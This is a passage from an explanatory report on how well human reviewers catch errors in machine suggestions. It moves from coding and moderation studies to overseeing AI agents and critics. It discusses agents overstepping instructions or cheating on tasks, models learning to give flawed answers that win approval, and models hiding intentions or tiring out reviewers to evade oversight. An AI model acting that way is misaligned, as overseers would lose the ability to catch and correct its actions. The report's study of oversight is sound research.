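The trials of coding software in Scandinavia and Taiwan didn't test whether coders got worse at coding by hand after months of using it. Dai's trial in Kaohsiung might provide an answer, because ten coders switched between software and hand coding for 13 weeks. Someone could recode a sample of the hand-coded summaries from October and December without seeing the original codes, then check whether the coders' unaided error rate had risen. The summaries sampled from each month would have to be similarly difficult, and there would be few from December, since coders did little by hand that month.

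Any claim that coders, catalogers or moderators will lose skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have done, is therefore an inference. An endoscopist has to notice a growth while the camera is moving, whereas a coder can reread a chart and a cataloger can look up a rule. But endoscopists still have to examine the whole bowel when the software is on, while a coder can submit a chart after reading only the highlighted passages and so may get even less practice.

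If coders do lose skill, their work will probably suffer most where the software fails to suggest a code, because finding a missing diagnosis takes much the same skill as coding without help. Coders could therefore be losing skill even if they still catch wrong suggestions at the same rate.

Software has already taken over some of the work that beginners could learn from. MEDLINE's software first replaced indexers, but not the senior staff who revised their work, on journals it handled well. Meta's classifiers decide the clear cases, so a new moderator sees fewer easy posts than one who started before automation. A new clinical coder can still get simple charts, but the software has already listed the likely codes.

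Newcomers may not learn less as a result of these changes, because employers can give them old cases to label without suggestions. Hospitals and libraries have many such cases in their archives. But this practice doesn't reduce the current workload, so a department that bought the software to save time may be reluctant to fund the practice.

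## Tests of ways to make reviewers catch more errors

An organization whose reviewers miss errors can change how it presents suggestions or choose more carefully which ones a person checks. Bonus pay and compulsory corrections did little to improve accuracy in Beck's experiment, and having a second person label every item blind is expensive, so researchers have tested cheaper procedures. A procedure reduces errors only if reviewers fix more additional mistakes than they introduce. Some procedures help reviewers catch many more wrong suggestions but lead them to make at least as many new errors.

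### Judging before seeing the suggestion

When reviewers choose a label before seeing the machine's suggestion, they notice if the two differ, and they have to give up their own answer to accept the machine's. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, a change to a task that makes people think when they make a decision.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. After exclusions, they analyzed results from 199 crowdworkers. For each photo of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the photos. Some participants answered before seeing its suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion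 and an explanation immediately.

| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, with no significant difference among the three forms. But about half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion then picked another wrong ingredient. People without AI did much better on the same photos.

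Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing probably made people less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that accuracy on those photos fell from about 72% to 67%. If so, forcing improves overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of suggestions are wrong, a higher error rate than most organizations would tolerate. The estimate is rough because small differences in the averages could be due to chance.

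Participants also found the forcing versions more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. An organization that chooses review software by asking staff which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they miss the most errors.

Tests in medicine have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave doctors a forcing exercise that didn't involve AI. According to AHRQ PSNet, the doctors thought it helped, but it didn't improve their diagnoses. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial from the same year in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether its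 opinion came before or after their own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer with citations from a program called CORA and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. No physicians saw CORA's answer before giving their own, so the study can't show whether that order would have been worse.

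Some labeling projects now use this order as a precaution. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators decided what a short sentence revealed about its speaker, such as being a vegetarian. They saw a model's labels only after making their own first judgments. A senior expert then examined selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The model helped find omissions. In the company's earlier hand-made labels, annotators had often missed about half of the cases where a label applied, though the team had deliberately chosen many examples on which people and the model disagreed. The team didn't measure whether delaying the model's labels helped annotators catch more of its errors.

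Breast screening programs can go further and keep the AI's opinion separate from the radiologist's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial that replaced the second of two radiologists with AI. The program needed half as many human readings and found about as many cancers, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. In the study's own experiment, AI gave the first opinion and a radiologist gave the second. The radiologists had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI instead of a colleague. But final accuracy was lower when AI went first (80.8%) than when a colleague did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

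How much time judging first adds depends on the job. A moderator choosing between two labels loses little time, but a clinical coder would have to code the whole chart by hand, losing most of the time the software saves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Many explanations give reviewers a reason to accept a suggestion without making it easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. In the earlier example of a reviewer saving effort, a one-minute check at a 5% error rate saved only 0.4 minutes (24 seconds) on average, so it wasn't worth doing. It would be worth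 doing if a link to the right passage cut the check to 20 seconds.

In a test of this idea, crowdworkers had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time, and some people also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate. On the small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference. A written list of the steps ("left, up, right") didn't help even on the largest mazes, presumably because following it was too much work. A larger bonus also reduced over-reliance, unlike the bonus in Beck's experiment.

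In a follow-up with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people will reject a suggestion they can easily see is wrong. Real software can rarely mark its mistakes like this, because a program that could detect the wall wouldn't have drawn a route through it.

Another option is to show only part of a solution, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial explanations worked less well than showing the complete solution, which fits the theory that people check more when checking is easy.

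Explanations are riskier when they make a wrong answer look well supported. In the physicians' study, Chanda and colleagues asked participants whether any of CORA's citations supported its answer. Physicians who had first answered correctly resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought there was one. Physicians who had first answered incorrectly also adopted CORA's right answer more often with a supporting citation (77% of the time) than without one (34%). The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so some of these differences may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

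Arguing against a person's first answer could also undo some of the benefit of having them answer first. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one a person had made or was likely to make. These explanations didn't reduce over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, perhaps because they were more persuasive.

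Giving people evidence without a verdict may avoid this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A fact-checking program searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups and compared the groups' results on the 280 sentences where the program was least confident.

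People who saw only the search results and quotes were right 79.3% of the time when the program's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Also showing people the program's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the program was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

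By a later round, the same pool of workers had become better at checking facts with practice, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than having no help. Professional reviewers have far more practice than these crowdworkers, so an organization should test any explanation on its own experienced staff before relying on it.

Explanations add little work for the reviewer if they are quick to read, and the structured ones in *Explainability and Hate Speech* saved moderators time. For clinical coding, this research suggests that a link to the relevant sentence would work better than a paragraph justifying the code.

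### Reviewing only the doubtful suggestions

Many programs can estimate how likely each suggestion is to be right. Confidence routing uses this estimate to send doubtful suggestions to people and accept the rest automatically. Unlike an on-screen low-confidence warning, which clinicians in Levy's study mostly ignored, routing changes which items people spend time on.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 suggestions, of which 500 are wrong, and 350 of those errors are among the 2,000 suggestions with the lowest confidence scores. Reviewers could check all 10,000 quickly or concentrate on those 2,000.

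| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 2,000 least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions that reviewers see | 500 | 350 |
| Catch rate on those suggestions | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong suggestions that reviewers miss | 250 | 70 |
| Wrong suggestions that nobody reviews | 0 | 150 |
| Errors left | 250 | 220 |

Routing leaves fewer machine errors in place and also leads reviewers to introduce fewer new ones. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct suggestions they see, they introduce 190 errors when they review everything and 33 when they review the 2,000 routed to them. The total number of wrong labels is then 440 with full review and 253 with routing.

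Routing leaves fewer errors than reviewing everything only if reviewers catch more than about 71% of the errors they see. If the catch rate stayed at 50%, routing would leave 325 of the original errors, more than reviewing everything would. There are two reasons to expect some improvement. Reviewers would have five times as long for each item if the total time stayed the same, and errors would be less rare, at 17.5% of the suggestions they saw instead of 5%. But extra time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error.

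Routing also depends on the program being less confident when it is wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, routing beats full review only when at least 313 of the 500 errors are among the 2,000 suggestions sent to reviewers. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 150 confident errors, because routing would not send them for review. If an update added 200 more confident errors, full review with a 50% catch rate would catch 100 of them, and routing would catch none.

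Jain and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They ran their fact-checking program 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. The program was right 87.7% of the time overall but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. Several crowdworkers labeled each of these 280 without help, and their majority label was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human labels for these sentences and the program's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the workers could see the program's evidence.

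The 280 sentences were about 15% of the total but contained 47% of the program's errors. About 125 of its 236 errors were in sentences that nobody reviewed, so accuracy could not exceed about 93.5% even if people labeled all 280 correctly. In the hypothetical queue above, if the 2,000 doubtful suggestions contained only 47% of the errors, routing would leave about 312 wrong labels, more than full review would.

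A program's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar material. Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a model to find toxic comments on Wikipedia and then ran it on comments from Reddit. Of the Reddit comments that the model rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, only 58% were. They had also tried a version of the model in a Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to turn it off because of its false alarms.

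A confidence label can also change how people treat items they still have to review. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who could open a separate list, designed for faster reading, of the examinations AI had tagged as normal. Some read all of these in one batch and then switched to other software for the rest. This may be a sensible use of time, but radiologists reading the "normal" batch still have to notice any cancer in it while expecting to find none.

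Organizations that use routing should therefore have people label a random sample of the items with high-confidence suggestions, without seeing the machine's answer. In the example, 150 of the 8,000 unreviewed suggestions are wrong, so a sample of 400 would contain seven or eight errors. That is enough to detect a sharp rise in errors after an update but not to measure the error rate precisely.

### Letting people decide where the model can act

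In conditional delegation, a person decides in advance which kinds of item the model can handle. For example, a moderator might let the model report comments it predicts are toxic, but only if they contain the word "you". This works if the model is good at telling insults from ordinary uses of "you", even if it does badly on other comments.

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers to write delegation rules, which limit the comments a model can act on, in an interface that let them search comments and see the model's predictions. For comparison, some wrote simple keyword rules that reported every comment containing a given word. On both Wikipedia and Reddit, a larger share of the reported comments were toxic when the model followed the delegation rules than when it acted on every comment. The delegation rules also did better than the keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where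 the model was weaker.

Some participants also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their rules as a set were less precise than simple keyword rules. The rules included common swear words, copied from the list, that people on Reddit often use harmlessly. So suggestions can mislead people who write rules as well as people who review individual posts.

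The experiment tested whether rules prevented wrong reports, not whether reviewers caught more of them. Participants wrote about ten rules in around ten minutes, much less time than it would take to read thousands of comments. But someone still has to deal with toxic comments that no rule covers, and recheck the rules when the model or the way people talk changes.

### Planting known errors

Airports face an extreme version of the rare-error problem, because almost no bags contain a weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the usual response, which is software that projects prerecorded images of guns, knives or bombs onto some of the X-rays that security officers inspect. Many countries require this system, which is meant to improve detection. Airports also use the results to identify officers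 who miss too many of the images.

Annotation projects do something similar when they mix in items whose answers they already know. Seeded errors are the equivalent for reviewers of machine labels. They make mistakes less rare and let the organization tell reviewers what they missed. They also allow it to estimate how many real errors remain:

real errors in the queue ≈ real errors caught × (seeded errors planted / seeded errors caught)

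Suppose an organization plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 60 of them, along with 240 real errors. If they catch the same share of both, there were 240 × 100/60 = 400 real errors, and 160 remain. With only 100 planted errors, sampling error means the true catch rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so roughly 105 to 235 real errors could remain.

The estimate is wrong if planted errors are easier or harder to spot than real ones. Beck's annotators caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of broken rules. If an organization planted only altered digits and its software made 100 errors that were all broken rules, reviewers would catch about 31 of them. The formula would then estimate 38 errors in total, with 7 remaining, when 69 actually remained.

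Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. In Levy's study, the omissions that researchers planted misled clinicians more than the software's own omissions did, so an estimate based on the planted ones would have overstated how many real ones clinicians missed.

Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some airport images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible placement, which could make the system less effective. An officer who learns to recognize pasted images may score well without getting better at finding weapons. A hospital could avoid this problem by reusing real mistakes made by its coding software, which auditors found by recoding charts without seeing the software's suggestions. It would need many kinds of mistakes, because people miss the rarest kinds most often.

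Reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting correct suggestions, which the catch rate doesn't measure. The organization should therefore also include suggestions it knows to be correct and count how often reviewers change them. The method adds to everyone's workload, and staff have to remove every planted error that reviewers accept so that it doesn't reach a bill or a public catalog.

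The table compares the evidence for each procedure with its main cost.

| Procedure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first and other cognitive forcing | Catch rate rose from 36% to 52% in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with no gain in overall accuracy; trials in medicine had mixed results | Much of the time saved by suggestions |
| Explanations | Vasconcelos and colleagues found fewer missed errors when explanations made hard tasks easier to check; Chanda and colleagues found that physicians often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one | Little reading time, but more misplaced trust if the explanation misleads |
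| Confidence routing | Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence, in the study by Jain and colleagues | Confident errors get no review unless someone checks a sample |
| Conditional delegation | Lai and colleagues found fewer false alarms than with the model alone, but no advantage over keyword rules on unfamiliar material | Writing and updating rules, and reviewing what they don't cover |
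| Seeded errors | Widely used in airports; accurate as a measure only if planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones | Making realistic errors, reviewing them and removing those that reviewers accept |

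## What the findings mean for supervising AI at scale

AI companies have the same problem as a hospital that uses medical coding software, but on a larger scale. Their models produce far more answers, code and actions than people can check, and some of this work is too hard for most people to judge. Methods for supervising AI on such work are called scalable oversight. Because that term covers both volume and difficulty, Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" for work that is hard to judge.

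Companies rely on human sign-off for the labels they use to train and test models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If raters keep missing the same kind of flaw, training does nothing to discourage it. In testing, a model scores too well against labels it has influenced.

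The field also relies on people to approve what AI agents do. An agent carries out a task by itself, for example by running commands on a programmer's computer, but many agents ask the user before doing anything risky. The proposed command is then the suggestion, and the user is the reviewer.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Early in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* stated that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither figure counts people who have stopped answering requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. According to a summary of Anthropic's research posted by CFA UK, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do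 so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably switched from approving each action to watching and intervening.

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. But users can reject a plan because they want something else, whereas most commands are routine. A 97% approval rate is also compatible with careful checking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that answers approval requests in place of the user. It approved 99.1% of real requests but denied 90.3% of test actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

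To measure directly how often reviewers catch errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They were least useful where the check failed, catching only 5% of the commands it missed compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

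Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers' own files were not at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. An earlier version of the automated check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

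The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who got through that many may already have been fast clickers, but fatigue is a likely cause. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a tool that asks for approval five times a day can be safer than one that asks 500 times, because the user still reads each request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that treated past approvals as permission for similar actions could then keep doing things the user does not want.

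Smaller experiments found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who approved each action individually let through about 40% of those seven.

Others wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they let through about 60% of overreaching actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

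Some requests are hard to judge because the screen omits information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the filename looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoices.

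Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 33% when they saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24% when the screen also summed up the consequence in a sentence. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance. People who saw the summary took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for those with the ordinary prompt, and refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8%.

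| Experiment | Requests that people should have refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The lowest catch rate comes from the experiment in which bad requests were rarest, which is consistent with research on rare errors. However, the tasks and participants differed too much between experiments to establish that rarity was the reason. Anthropic's experiment is closest to a programmer's normal day, so its figure is probably the best guide to how well people review commands at work.

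Failures outside the laboratory have similar causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

### When cheating is rare

How often a reviewer's objections are right depends on how often the agent does something wrong, such as cheating on a task. In its tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the program that looks for cheating can miss some cases.

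Suppose four agents cheat in 0.8%, 4%, 8% and 60% of runs, and the reviewer catches 50% of cheats and wrongly objects to 2% of honest runs. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs of each agent. All of these rates are illustrative.

| Hypothetical agent | Cheats in 1,000 runs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
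| Agent B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Agent C | 80 | 40 | 40 | 18 | 68% |
| Agent D | 600 | 300 | 300 | 8 | 97% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but five out of six objections to agent A's work are wrong. A reviewer who is repeatedly told that their objections are wrong may well stop objecting. The choice of agent also matters far more here than the review does, since agent A would leave 8 cheats in place without any review, while agent D leaves 300 even with it. Lyberg's advice to give the first coding to the best coders applies to agents too.

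The example also shows why approval rates are a poor measure of how well people review a good model. This reviewer approves 97.6% of Astra's runs. One who caught no cheats would approve 98.0%, and one who caught all eight would approve 97.2%. A company could hardly tell these reviewers apart without planting errors or rechecking a sample.

Real false-alarm rates could be much higher than 2%. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, a reviewer with an ordinary prompt would find about four of agent A's eight cheats and raise 83 false alarms. With the consequence screen, they would find six and raise about 140 false alarms. Reviewers who knew that bad requests were rare would probably object less often but also miss more of them.

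### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's work to help a human reviewer. In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticize summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

For every 10 flaws an unaided person found, an assisted person reported about 15, of which about 10 came directly from the model and only about five were their own. The model had no doubt already listed some that assisted people would have found themselves. But they may also have searched less, as Levy's clinicians did in the text that the software hadn't marked.

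In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by a model, then used the results to train a critic called CriticGPT. Other contractors reviewed code with the critic's comments already filled in. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. Compared with the critic's own reviews, theirs were no more thorough but contained fewer invented problems.

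These contractors improved the critic's output mainly by removing false alarms, so they weren't rubber-stamping it, but they did little to find what it had missed. Mammogram readers were also better at dismissing the software's false marks than at finding the cancers it hadn't marked.

Researchers also ran CriticGPT on training answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When its critique pointed out a problem, a second person rated the answer much lower in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques probably drew attention to the worst answers, but they may also have led some raters to treat minor flaws as serious.

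Critics are now part of everyday work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that one reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI and that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. They clearly don't obey every comment, though this doesn't prove that they pick the right ones. The researchers want the critic to make only comments that are worth a programmer's time. They express a comment's value as

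value = P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

Here P is the chance that the comment is right, S is the time it saves if so, V is the time it takes to check, and F is the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a comment is 60% likely to be right and would save 100 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes beyond the check itself. If checking takes 20 minutes, the comment is worth 60 − 20 − 4 = 36 minutes. If it takes an hour, the value is −4 minutes, and the programmer would be better off without the comment. In a talk at FAR.AI, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher described a check that did take an hour, on a comment that looked wrong but turned out to be right.

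OpenAI accepts that its critic will miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore call over-reliance "a serious risk", because a team might treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. The 52.7% figure doesn't measure how often teams do this, since it covers only the comments the critic made. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found the opposite problem in language models reviewing chip designs, which rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs, leaving people to sort out the false alarms.

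Some evidence suggests that people move toward a critic's view. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is very weak evidence because it comes from only four ratings of one paper.

A larger test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), had a more encouraging result. People saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, and they did no worse than people without help when it was wrong. Having to choose between two answers may have kept them thinking.

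### How far the comparison goes

Studies of routine labeling may overstate how reliable human review will be for advanced AI. A clinical coder can often check a code by opening one sentence, and nobody trained the coding software to win the coder's approval. Models trained on human ratings are rewarded for winning approval, and Saunders and colleagues warn that such a model could learn to give answers that look good but have flaws people tend to overlook. The work may also be too difficult for the reviewer to check. In Beck's study, errors that required understanding the rules were too difficult for most annotators.

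Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 crowdworkers questions they mostly couldn't answer, about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a language model that they knew was usually right. The model had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but people who consulted it scored 71%, so they would have done better to accept its answers.

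In an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

On the other hand, people who review advanced AI may have more time and better tools than moderators. CriticGPT's contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it, while moderators may have seconds. Checking can also be easier than doing the work, because one failed test is enough to reject a program. AI assistance can also be designed so that reviewers defer to it less. When Recchia's participants first read arguments for both answers, they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although their overall score of 73% was no higher than the model's.

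Approving suggested codes or headings is most like approving an agent's commands, because both are quick, repetitive and usually harmless. It is much less like judging a long piece of research, where a reviewer has time to look closely but may not recognize a mistake.

Reviewing commands differs from reviewing catalog headings because somebody may be trying to deceive the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to give them harmless-looking summaries. Replacing the tired user with an AI reviewer solves only part of this problem. The OpenAI researchers who built such a reviewer warn that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the model's requests may look harmless.

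### Laws that require a human reviewer

Some laws require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. The best-known criticism of this approach is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people can't reliably do what the policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In his view, they also shift blame from the agencies and vendors who chose a system to the employee who signs off on its output. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly warns that mandatory oversight of business agents can give false assurance when reviewers are unable to check the agents' work.

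Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewers. The public would then have a say. Anthropic's experiment is the kind of evidence Green has in mind, and a catch rate of 13.6% would be hard to present as a safeguard.

Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but think better rules could make oversight work. Johann Laux proposes building distrust of overseers into institutions, for example by having several people decide together and requiring them to give reasons. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A Claude Code user can refuse any command, but after 50 requests may not be paying enough attention to do so. These conditions help explain why a review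 fails, but an organization still has to measure the catch rate to find out whether it is failing.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments move the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

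Article 14 covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, so it probably doesn't apply to most library catalogs or coding agents. Where it does apply, awareness alone may not help much, just as Fleck and Mitroff's warning against automatic answers didn't prevent many misses. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure the rate by planting errors.

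The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This comes closer to independent review, but both people know which match the machine proposed, so the same wrong suggestion could mislead them both.
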